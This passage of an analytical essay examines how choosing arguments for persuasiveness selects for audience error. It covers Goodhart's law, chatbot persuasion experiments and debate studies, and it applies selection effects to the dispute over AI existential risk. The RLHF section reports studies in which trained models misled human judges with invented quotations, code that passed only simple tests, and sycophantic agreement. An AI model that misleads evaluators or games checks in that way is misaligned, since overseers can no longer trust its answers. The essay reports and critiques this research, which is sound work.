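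Mercier and Sperber also cite Petty and Cacioppo's exam experiments as evidence that motivated people judge arguments accurately. O'Keefe's objection about bachelors applies to these experiments, although the two judges' ratings partly answer it. The Nijmegen result is harder to reconcile with the theory, because those students were judging someone else's arguments, and the theory predicts that people reason well when they do that.

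Vigilance also fails to catch an argument's false premises when the listener already accepts them, because she can check a claim only against her own beliefs.

In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* (2011), the psychologist Jonathan Evans accepted that reasoning may have evolved primarily for argument, but held that it later also came to support reflective thought and important decisions. His disagreement with the theory is mostly about what reasoning is for, so both sides could accept the same findings about how well people judge arguments.

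In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier argued more broadly that people aren't gullible. In his view, propaganda, advertising and political campaigns change far fewer minds than most people think, and when people misjudge whom to trust, they more often trust too little than too much. This is a useful correction, but people can be hard to persuade without being good judges of arguments, since someone who rejects almost every argument will reject sound ones too. And if people mainly look for flaws in unwelcome arguments, as Taber and Lodge found among the politically knowledgeable, they will tend to be persuaded by arguments that fit what they already think.

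### Fallacies and probabilities

Textbooks often list fallacies, types of argument that are supposed to be bad whatever their subject. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, examined three and found that each has the same structure as arguments that people widely accept. They concluded that the standard examples are weak because of their content, and that probability theory can be used to distinguish good arguments from bad ones with the same structure.

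One of the three is the argument from ignorance, such as "Nobody has shown that this drug is harmful, so it is safe." Suppose that trials never find harm in a safe drug and would detect a harmful one 90% of the time. Finding no harm is then ten times as likely if the drug is safe as if it is harmful, which is strong evidence of safety. If the trials would detect a harmful drug only 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1, and the argument is very weak. A buyer who treats a seller's silence as bad news is also arguing from ignorance, and the argument is good if the seller probably had evidence he could have shown.

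A slippery-slope argument claims that one step will lead to a disaster. If the disaster is four steps away from the proposal and each step is 90% likely to follow from the one before, the chance of disaster is about 66%. If each step is 50% likely, it is about 6%. Circular arguments, the third type, can also have some force. A doctor might conclude from a rash that a child has measles, then say that it is a measles rash because the child has measles. The rash is still evidence of measles if measles causes such rashes more often than other illnesses do.

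The same approach can take account of who is speaking. Traditional methods of evaluating arguments leave this out, according to Hahn, Harris and Corner in *Argument Content and Argument Source*. If a source says yes to 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, its yes has a likelihood ratio of 9. At 60% and 40%, the ratio is 1.5. So it can be reasonable to rely on a speaker's expertise, as the less involved students in Missouri did, especially on a subject you can't judge yourself.

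Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, tested whether people's judgments of these fallacies respond to the factors that matter in the probability calculation. They concluded that the probabilistic approach extends to everyday argument. Mercier and Sperber, reviewing this and similar work, say people generally reject such arguments when they are fallacious and otherwise believe them to the degree that they are well grounded.

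But people are usually poor at working with probabilities, so they may see which of two arguments is stronger and still misjudge how strong either one is. These errors multiply when an advocate has many arguments. Suppose he gives ten independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Together they should move a listener from even odds to about 2.6 to 1. If she treats each ratio as 1.5, she will end up at about 58 to 1.

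### Does arguing well pay?

O'Keefe's *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises his reviews of experiments that compared two versions of a message, one of which did something that argumentation theorists recommend. It also includes experiments on messages that mention objections without answering them.

| What one version does | Studies | Average effect on persuasion (correlation) |
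|---|---|---|
| States its conclusion explicitly | 17 | 0.10 |
| Makes its conclusion more specific | 18 | 0.10 |
| Names its sources | 13 | 0.07 |
| Spells out its supporting argument | 18 | 0.14 |
| Answers opposing arguments instead of ignoring them | 42 | 0.08 |
| Mentions opposing arguments without answering them | 65 | −0.05 |

These effects are small. A correlation of 0.10 roughly corresponds to 55% of people agreeing with one version and 45% with the other. O'Keefe concluded that, on these basic points, speakers don't have to choose between arguing responsibly and persuading people. That seems right, but the recommended practices mostly concern clarity and openness, and someone arguing for a false claim can follow them too.

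The last row is more troubling. O'Keefe regards mentioning an objection without answering it as a failure to defend one's position, but some objections have no good answer. A speaker who admits this persuades slightly fewer people than one who leaves the objection out. Yudkowsky's curious inquirer, who lists the signs in favour of both boxes, would also be slightly less persuasive.

O'Keefe discusses clearer conflicts between persuasiveness and good argument in *Normatively Responsible Advocacy* (2006). People view an operation more favourably if they hear that 90% of patients survive than if they hear that 10% die. Both descriptions give the same information, so the difference in persuasiveness can't come from soundness. He also cites evidence that people overestimate the dangers of smoking, and that those who think it more dangerous are less likely to smoke. A campaigner who gave people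 accurate figures might therefore persuade fewer of them not to smoke.

Repetition can persuade people without any argument. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate how likely statements were to be true, on three occasions two weeks apart. The students grew more confident in the statements that appeared every time, whether they were true or false. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition could make people rate a false statement as truer even when they knew the correct answer. These experiments used single statements, so they apply to arguments mainly through their premises. A listener may not think to question a premise she has heard often.

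### When persuasiveness tracks soundness

Motivation helps people judge arguments, because a listener who doesn't care about the answer may never examine them. But the results from the Nijmegen students show that motivation isn't enough, at least when the flaw is in the evidence and the promised benefit is attractive.

People who know a subject can more easily test an argument's premises and think of other explanations, but they may also have a side to defend. A dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, reports that experiments have given inconsistent results on whether a personal stake makes people judge messages more evenly. It proposes that a stake has this effect only in people with little prior knowledge of the topic, and reports some support for this from two experiments. Knowledge therefore helps people judge arguments most when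 they would be content with either answer.

It also matters whether the listener can check the steps. Mercier and Sperber report that people who fail a logic puzzle on their own generally accept the right solution once someone explains it, because they can see that each step works. Listeners can rarely do this with arguments about policy, since they can't rerun the year the university introduced the exam and leave out the tutorials.

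Suppose a mechanic has to drive a car home and hears a colleague explain why its brakes are squealing. She is well placed to judge the explanation, because a mistake could hurt her, she knows about brakes, and she can take off the wheel and look. The car's owner has just as much reason to care, but he has to go by how convincing the explanation sounds.

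## Why does selecting arguments for persuasiveness produce convincing falsehoods?

A clever arguer can write many arguments, try them out on people and give the car's owner only the one those people find most convincing. People find an argument convincing partly because it is good and partly because they misjudge it, so he selects for their mistakes as well as for quality.

### The best of a hundred arguments

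A simple model shows how much of each he gets. Suppose that

persuasiveness = soundness + error

where the error is how far the audience overrates the argument, or underrates it if the error is negative. Soundness varies from one argument to the next along a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors follow a bell curve of their own, also with an average of 0, and are unrelated to soundness. The arguer writes 100 arguments and keeps the most persuasive.

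If the errors vary as much as soundness does, the chosen argument will on average look about 3.5 units strong and be about 1.8 units sound. If the errors vary three times as much, it will on average look about 7.9 units strong and be about 0.8 units sound. The soundest of the 100 arguments would average 2.5 units of soundness, but the arguer will usually choose a different one.

The first number in each pair is the average apparent strength of the winning argument. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve averages 2.508 standard deviations above the mean, and the variances of independent quantities (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. When the errors have a standard deviation of 1, persuasiveness has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so the winner's apparent strength averages 2.508 × √2 = 3.55. When the errors have a standard deviation of 3, the variance is 1 + 9 = 10, and the average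 rises to 2.508 × √10 = 7.93.

The second number follows from symmetry. If soundness and error have identical bell curves, nothing distinguishes them once they are added together, so on average each accounts for half of the total. An error with a variance of 9 behaves like the sum of nine independent errors with a variance of 1. Persuasiveness is then the sum of ten interchangeable parts, one of which is soundness, so soundness accounts for a tenth of the total on average. In general, if the errors have variance v,

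expected soundness = persuasiveness ÷ (1 + v)

A listener who knows v can use this shrinkage formula to correct her first impression. The formula doesn't include the number of arguments the arguer tried, so an argument that looks 3.5 strong has an expected soundness of 1.8 whether he found it on the first attempt or the hundredth. Searching makes her more likely to hear such an argument, and a listener who takes it at face value will then be further off. The number of attempts still matters for whether the claim is true, as in Gwern's example of the advocate with ten arguments.

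### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law

Decision analysts run into the same problem when they rank projects by estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered three options that are all worth zero. The estimate of each is right on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, because picking the highest selects the one with the largest upward error. Someone who picks that option should therefore expect to get 0.85 less than estimated.

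Smith and Winkler recommended Bayesian methods that shrink the estimates, as the formula above does. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog whose author had independently published a similar paper, both papers used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method can use the spread of all the options to decide how much to shrink each estimate. A clever arguer's audience can't easily do that because it never sees the arguments he threw away.

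The optimizer's curse is one case of Goodhart's law, often stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when someone tries to use them for control. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and persuasiveness can fail as a measure of soundness in all four.

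| Type | Choosing basketball players by height | Choosing arguments by persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is shorter | The winning argument is less sound than it looks |
| Extremal | The tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk | People who judge ordinary arguments well may misjudge an extremely polished one |
| Causal | Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball | The arguer adds length because good arguments tend to be long |
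| Adversarial | Players lie about their height | The arguer learns what his audience rewards and supplies it |

The model of soundness plus error is an example of regressional Goodhart, the mildest variant of Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) points out that nobody can fully avoid this effect, because it occurs whenever a measure is inexact. The remedy in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) is to "just use Bayes", which here means applying the shrinkage formula. Garrabrant adds that one should still choose the option with the highest score, since it is the best bet even though the score is too high. If a second measure has independent errors, one can choose by the first and use the second to estimate how good the choice is. An audience could do this by showing the winning argument to someone with different blind spots.

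The other three types are harder to correct. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) discusses the causal type. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a system that learns to rate answers may learn to reward length, and selecting for high ratings then produces longer answers that are no better.

### When the claim is false

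In the model so far, the most persuasive argument gets sounder on average as the arguer tries more arguments. If the errors vary as much as soundness does, the most persuasive of 10,000 arguments has an average soundness of 2.7, compared with 1.8 for the most persuasive of 100. An arguer who can pick any conclusion, or who is arguing for a true one, may therefore find sounder arguments by trying more of them.

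This works only if there are sounder arguments to find, and a false claim has a limited supply of them. Some good evidence will favor a false claim, as when an empty box has a blue stamp, but an arguer may soon run out of it. For simplicity, suppose every argument for the false claim has a soundness of 0, while arguments for the true claim vary as before. The table shows how strong the winning argument looks on average.

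| Standard deviation of the audience's errors | Best of 100 for the true claim | Best of 100 for the false claim | Best of 10,000 for the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 7.5 | 11.6 |

Everything in the last two columns is error. The arguer for the false claim can't find sounder arguments, so searching harder only gets him arguments that the audience overrates more. If the audience's errors vary as much as soundness does, the audience will find the best of 10,000 arguments for the falsehood more convincing than the best of 100 for the truth. If the errors vary three times as much, the two claims look nearly equally convincing even when both sides search equally hard. Raising the ceiling from 0 to 1 would add 1 to every number in the last two columns, but further search would still add only error.

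### Rare blind spots and shared mistakes

If an audience's errors follow a bell curve, very large errors are extremely rare, but real audiences may make them more often. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1, except that one argument in 1,000 hits a blind spot that makes it look 20 units stronger. The most persuasive of 10 arguments has an average soundness of 1.1, and the most persuasive of 100 has 1.6. But among 1,000 arguments, there is a 63% chance that at least one hits the blind spot and wins regardless of its soundness, so the larger search lowers the winner's average soundness to about 1.0.

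In this example an even larger search would help again, because the arguer would have several blind-spot arguments to choose from and would tend to pick a sounder one. With heavy-tailed errors, where extremes are much more common than on a bell curve, there is always a bigger blind spot to find. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), analysed someone who accepts only options that score above a threshold and keeps raising the threshold. They proved that if errors are independent of true value and extreme errors are rare enough, the expected value of the accepted options rises without limit, provided that true value has no ceiling. If errors are heavy-tailed and true value is much less so, the expected value falls back to the average, the same as choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), found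 that when extreme errors are common enough, a higher score goes with a lower true value among the top scorers.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two AI systems that rate text according to human preferences and found little sign of heavy tails in their scores. This is mildly reassuring about those two systems, but it is weaker evidence about human audiences, who may have larger blind spots on subjects such as religion or their own children.

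Errors can also be correlated with soundness. Sound arguments often need qualifications, and O'Keefe's reviews found that speakers who admit to an objection they can't answer persuade slightly fewer people. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 3 and people tend to underrate sounder arguments, so that the correlation between soundness and error is −0.2. The most persuasive of 100 arguments then has an average soundness of 0.3, compared with 0.8 if errors are independent of soundness. At a correlation of −1/3, searching for the most persuasive argument doesn't improve soundness. If the correlation is more negative than that, the chosen argument is on average less sound than one picked at random, and searching through more arguments makes it worse. If people instead overrate sounder arguments, with a correlation of 0.2, the average rises to 1.2. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that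 independence probably doesn't hold in practice, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a version of the theory that doesn't assume it.

Asking more people may not help if they make the same mistakes. Suppose that nine judges each have errors with a standard deviation of 3. If their errors are independent, averaging their ratings cuts the standard deviation to 1, and the highest-rated of 100 arguments has a soundness of 1.8. If half the variance of their errors comes from a prejudice they all share, its soundness is only 1.0, and with a thousand judges it would still be less than 1.1.

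### Picking the most persuasive reply

Experiments with chatbots come close to testing this model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 British political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation in which the chatbot tried to persuade them of it. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

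The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. In some conversations, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the researchers used the one that the reward model scored highest. With two openly available models, this moved opinions 2.3 points further on average. For the smaller of them, the total effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. An AI system checked the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

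A drop of 2.2 points is small, but other ways of making the chatbots persuasive reduced accuracy more. The most persuasive of eight prompts told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, and it was 27% more persuasive than a prompt that just told the model to be as persuasive as possible. With this prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. In the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, opinions moved 15.9 points and about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with averages of 9.4 points and 16% over all conversations.

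The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. The number of claims did predict persuasion, with each additional claim moving opinions by about 0.3 points. Participants seem to have given nearly as much weight to false claims as to true ones, perhaps because few participants could check them. The most persuasive methods therefore favoured models that made many claims, and those models got more of them wrong. This resembles the example of answer length, with the number of claims in place of the number of words.

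One training method didn't fit the pattern. Models trained to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made claims that were 4.9 points more accurate, but the models were no more persuasive. The study also provides little evidence about soundness beyond the accuracy of individual claims, because political questions seldom have agreed answers that would show whether people moved towards the truth.

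### Training on approval

Developers also select for approval when they train ordinary chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgments, then adjust the chatbot so its answers score highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this produces better answers or only more convincing ones.

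The researchers used tasks with known answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote programs, and 10 engineering and computing students had ten minutes to test each one. For the story task, they used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbots.

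| Task | Rise in approval after training (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. On the stories, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and backed them with invented or carefully chosen quotations. On the programs, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests. After this training, incorrect programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness directly instead, the models got more answers right, and their wrong answers fooled people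 far less often.

Later work has weakened the evidence from the stories. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), found that the code cut the stories so short that the remaining text was not enough to answer about 87% of the questions. The reward model didn't see the story. The chatbot therefore had almost no way to become more accurate, and could improve its score only by sounding better, like the arguer for the false claim in the table.

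Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, gave the full story to both systems and switched to a newer chatbot. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer chatbot, its accuracy after training was little better than chance. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't use human evaluators. They found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems, though they would be "somewhat surprised" if flaws like this explained most of the effect on those problems.

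In a version of the critique on LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers replied that many companies have to shorten long texts during training. They said they had hidden the story from the reward model because people with limited time can't check long documents either. That may be a fair picture of some human supervision, but it narrows the finding to supervisors who can't check the answers and chatbots that often can't work them out.

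Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback (RLHF) creates an incentive to mislead, and they say products trained on user feedback have already done so. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the related problem of chatbots agreeing with whatever the user already thinks. It cites earlier studies in which some forms of this sycophancy grew stronger after RLHF, possibly because the people giving feedback preferred agreeable answers. If most of them share that preference, collecting more feedback won't solve the problem.

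### Can a competent judge solve the problem?

The repaired experiment supports the objection that the best way to convince a competent judge is to be right. The model also supports it, up to a point. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of 100 arguments for the true claim appears to have a strength of 2.8, compared with 1.3 for the best of 100 arguments for the false claim. The arguer for the false claim would need to try about 50 million arguments for his best one to look as strong as the true claim's best.

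Judges are usually competent about some questions and not others, and people rely on persuasiveness most when they can't check a claim themselves. Even a judge who is nearly always right may have a rare blind spot, and an arguer who tries enough arguments will find it.

The effect of selecting for persuasiveness also depends on whether the judge hears from an opposing adviser. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about stories that the judge, an AI model, couldn't read. AI advisers that had read the story wrote several arguments for an assigned answer, and the researchers kept the one that a separate model rated most persuasive. Choosing from more arguments made the judge less accurate when it heard from only one adviser, but made the same judge more accurate when two advisers argued for opposite answers.

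The single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, and selection made those arguments more convincing too. If every adviser convinced the judge, the judge would be right only half the time. A judge who hears both sides can compare them, and the adviser with the right answer has more evidence in the story to quote. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) adds that if a tactic such as repetition works equally well for true and false answers, encouraging advisers to use it shouldn't make a judge more accurate. So the judge in the two-sided debates must have been responding at least partly to something that was easier to produce for the right answer.

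## Which arguments about AI risk reach us, and who answers them?

In the debate experiments, the researchers decided which arguments the judge heard, but in public disputes listeners do much of the selecting themselves by deciding when to stop listening. The dispute over AI risk is an example. Some people believe that AI systems more capable than humans could escape our control and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The argument for this is long, and many people who reject it have heard only part of it. Most people who know it in detail seem to believe it.

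### Who stays for the last argument

The economist Philip Trammell described how this pattern can arise whether or not the claim is true. The LessWrong post *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes his explanation at length. Someone hears a first round of arguments for an unusual claim. If she doesn't find them compelling, she loses interest. If she does, she raises her remaining objections and hears a second round in reply. How compelling a round seems depends partly on its real strength and partly on chance, as in the soundness-plus-error model. After several rounds, most of the people still listening believe the claim, because those who weren't persuaded have stopped listening.

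Suppose 10,000 people hear the first of five rounds. At each round, 80% accept the arguments and stay, and 20% leave for good.

| Round | People who hear it | People who reject it and leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 6,400 | 1,280 |
| 4 | 5,120 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 4,096 | 819 |

Of the 4,096 people who hear the last round, 3,277 (80%) accept it and believe the claim. But if all 10,000 had to listen to the whole case, only 33% would accept every part.

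The sceptics outnumber the believers two to one, but they disagree with one another. Only 2,000 of them share the most common objection, which is to the first round. Believers can truthfully tell someone who left at round 3 that 80% of the people who heard that round rejected her objection, and they can tell every other sceptic the same about the round at which they left. Each figure is fair, but it would be a mistake to infer from the five majorities that most people would accept the whole case.

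The example assumes that people who leave never come back, that the conclusion needs all five rounds, and that a person's reaction to one round doesn't predict her reaction to the next. Charlie Steiner, who commented on the post, imagined people who sample all the arguments at different rates and eventually tire of the subject, and he thought this would make little difference.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with expertise in AI and found that their doubts came in clusters. Those who thought that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Suppose, then, that half of the 10,000 people accept each round with a probability of 95% and the other half with a probability of 65%,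 so that the average for a single round is still 80%. Then 44% of everyone would accept the whole case, but 90% of those who hear the last round would accept it, and more than four-fifths of the people who hear that round would come from the half who are easier to convince.

None of this shows that the claim is false, because a true claim loses listeners too. Suppose there are five rounds, and each would convince 90% of its listeners if the claim were true and 80% if it were false, independently of the other rounds. If unconvinced listeners leave after each round, then among people who had heard all five, 90% would believe a true claim and 80% a false one, so meeting a well-informed believer is evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. If we could pick people at random and make them listen to the end, 59% would accept a true claim and 33% a false one, so a believer from that group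 would be evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.8.

### When the first step is the weak one

People dropping out also affects who is left to find mistakes in the later rounds. Noosphere89 quotes a writer known as 1a3orn, who pointed out that a movement with bad early arguments will face fewer objections to its later ones. He compared this to email scams in which the sender claims to be from Nigeria. The obviously implausible story puts off sceptical people at the start, so the scammer doesn't waste time on them.

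If only 20% of people accepted round 1 in the example, and 80% accepted each later round as before, 1,024 people would hear the last round. Of these, 205 would reject it, down from 819, and 819 would accept it, down from 3,277. The movement would be much smaller, but its believers would face fewer informed critics. 1a3orn added that a leader's rudeness can have the same effect, since fewer people will bother to read him. In his view, belief systems that drive critics away early tend to survive, whether or not their members intend this.

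Another commenter, Raemon, wrote that he was slow to accept the case for AI risk because it was complicated, and he could imagine clever arguers convincing him of it even if it were false. He changed his mind over four years, partly because the replies he read, including some by the economist Robin Hanson, didn't seem to address the main points. Weak replies are some evidence for the case, since a bad argument should attract good objections. But a critic who left at round 2 will write only about round 2, and a reader who has accepted all five rounds will probably think the critic has missed the point. Noosphere89 replied that bad criticism does count in favour of a claim, but that the selection effect is so hard to remove that arguments can provide only very limited evidence.

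### Who searches for the arguments

Trammell's listeners choose how much of an existing case to hear. In a 2023 essay, the forecaster Nuño Sempere argued that selection also affects which arguments exist. He was uneasy about very high estimates of AI risk, such as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070, partly because he thought people do more to find, write up and spread arguments for high risk than rebuttals. This might happen because someone who becomes convinced that AI may kill everyone has a strong reason to spend years improving the argument and teaching it to others, while someone who finds it unconvincing usually goes back to other work.

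In the soundness-plus-error model, the best of 10,000 arguments for a falsehood could look stronger than the best of 100 for the truth. Sempere worries that the two sides of the AI dispute may have searched for arguments roughly this unequally.

Sempere conceded that putting a feeling of unease into words can turn into rationalisation, and that he was largely reacting to a view he had met between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still held. He still thought AI risk was important. The first concession is serious in light of Yudkowsky's driver with the squealing brakes, because Sempere began with a feeling and then looked for reasons. But readers can allow for this because he told them.

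A common reply to this complaint is that it's easier to find arguments that the Earth is round than that it's flat, and nobody takes this as a sign of bias. If the case for AI risk is right, a thorough and fair search would also produce more arguments for it than against it. We can't tell from the imbalance alone which explanation is correct. We would also need to know how hard each side looked.

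*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* gives some evidence about how the search began to attract money. It describes how Open Philanthropy, a large American charitable funder, came to make AI safety a priority. Its staff held informal discussions with researchers and investors who had publicly raised the alarm. Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, wrote that no academic field could claim the relevant expertise, and that he knew of nobody who had clearly put more thought into the issue than the philosopher Nick Bostrom or the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. He may well have been right, but the people who have thought longest about a claim are mostly those who found the early arguments for it convincing, so a funder who consults them hears little from people who found those arguments unconvincing.

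### What a shortage of rebuttals shows

Critics of the idea that AI could cause an existential catastrophe have had plenty of publicity, but Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) say in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* that academics have given these critics' scepticism little rigorous treatment. They reconstruct three popular arguments themselves. The Distraction Argument is that worrying about extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is causing now. The other two are the Argument from Human Frailty and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. That someone other than the critics had to turn these objections into explicit arguments suggests that careful rebuttals are scarce.

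A shortage of rebuttals, like a drug trial that finds no harm, is good evidence only if people would probably have found a problem had there been one. Suppose a strong case would attract a careful rebuttal 10% of the time. If critics have every reason to look for flaws and a weak case would attract one 90% of the time, the absence of a rebuttal favours the case being strong by a likelihood ratio of 9. If critics have little to gain and a weak case would attract one only 30% of the time, the ratio is about 1.3.

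A shortage of careful criticism might mean that the case for AI risk is strong, that critics get little reward for the work, or that they never studied the case closely enough to answer it. We would expect different results under each explanation if sceptics studied the whole case, or if careful criticism began to earn money and prestige.

| Explanation | If sceptics study the whole case | If careful criticism starts to pay |
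|---|---|---|
| The case is strong | Many change their minds | Few good rebuttals appear |
| Critics get little reward | Most stay sceptical and can say why | Many good rebuttals appear |
| Critics never engaged | They misstate the case at first, and their later views depend on how good it is | Many rebuttals appear, but the early ones miss the point |

Field's survey suggests that many AI experts haven't engaged with the arguments about AI risk. Of his respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. "Scalable oversight", for example, covers methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew the term, 15% agreed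 that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

But the drop-out model predicts the same correlation even if knowing more changes nobody's mind, because people who reject the early arguments don't go on to learn the vocabulary of the later ones. Scott Alexander's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) reported a similar correlation (0.47) between knowing about AI and thinking it important. He remarked that people probably study the subject because they think it matters.

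Experiments give a better idea of how information affects concern about AI risk. After reading essays on the subject, Alexander's readers became slightly more concerned, by about 0.5 points on average, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. Those who had known only a little about the subject moved by 0.8 points, not much more than the rest. Field gave his respondents short passages to read, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and, as a comparison, a news article that didn't mention existential risk. He couldn't distinguish the effects from chance. But the passages took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people reached the questions that followed. About 10% of the people he contacted responded, so the sample may also have missed the least interested sceptics.

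AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran an informal survey of Americans about arguments for AI risk. According to a comment on the results, adding counterarguments dramatically reversed the arguments' effect. The commenter suggested adding a response to each counterargument, and wondered whether that would reverse the effect again. If it did, public opinion would depend heavily on which side's reply people had heard last.

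### Sceptics who heard the whole case

A 2022 forecasting tournament came closest to making people hear every round of the argument. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how 169 specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of accurate prediction, discussed threats to humanity. They had incentives both to forecast accurately and to make persuasive arguments. The specialists were more worried, especially about AI, and after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views.

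Some of the same researchers followed this with an eight-week project on AI in 2023. They recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

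Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so the sceptics had engaged with the case for concern and still weren't convinced. That is some evidence that the case is less compelling than its supporters think. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers hadn't picked the sceptics for their scepticism, although the superforecasters in the earlier tournament didn't move much either. The selection may also have favoured the concerned side's case, since Open Philanthropy funded the project and its staff suggested some of the concerned participants. The sceptics' arguments did just as little to convince the concerned group.

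The two groups seem to have disagreed about what kind of argument to trust. The concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were little use for predicting the future. In the drop-out model's terms, the sceptics heard all five rounds without accepting the first. The groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction. On that question, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the median concerned participant gave 40%.

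The past accuracy of superforecasters and specialists doesn't show which group to believe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those questions were about the near term, and the dispute is mainly about what will happen later.

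### Interests on the other side

People also have reasons to ignore or attack arguments for AI risk. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, points out that many AI researchers and executives depend on unrestricted development for their careers, funding and stock options, and compares them to tobacco company representatives. He reports that senior researchers contacted the people who wrote a paper on deliberately harmful AI, worried about its effect on AI research funding. He also suggests that people may resist the idea of superintelligence because it threatens their sense of self-worth.

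Yampolskiy is himself an advocate. He has put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and he calls some of his opponents "deniers". He lists 35 objections to concern about AI, so short rebuttals are plentiful, but a list of objections compiled by an opponent is filtered evidence too. He acknowledges that some sceptics have met only weak versions of the case for concern. Field makes a similar point about the press, where readers often find cartoonish stories that resemble the *Terminator* films. A person who hears that version first may stop listening before anyone offers her a better one.

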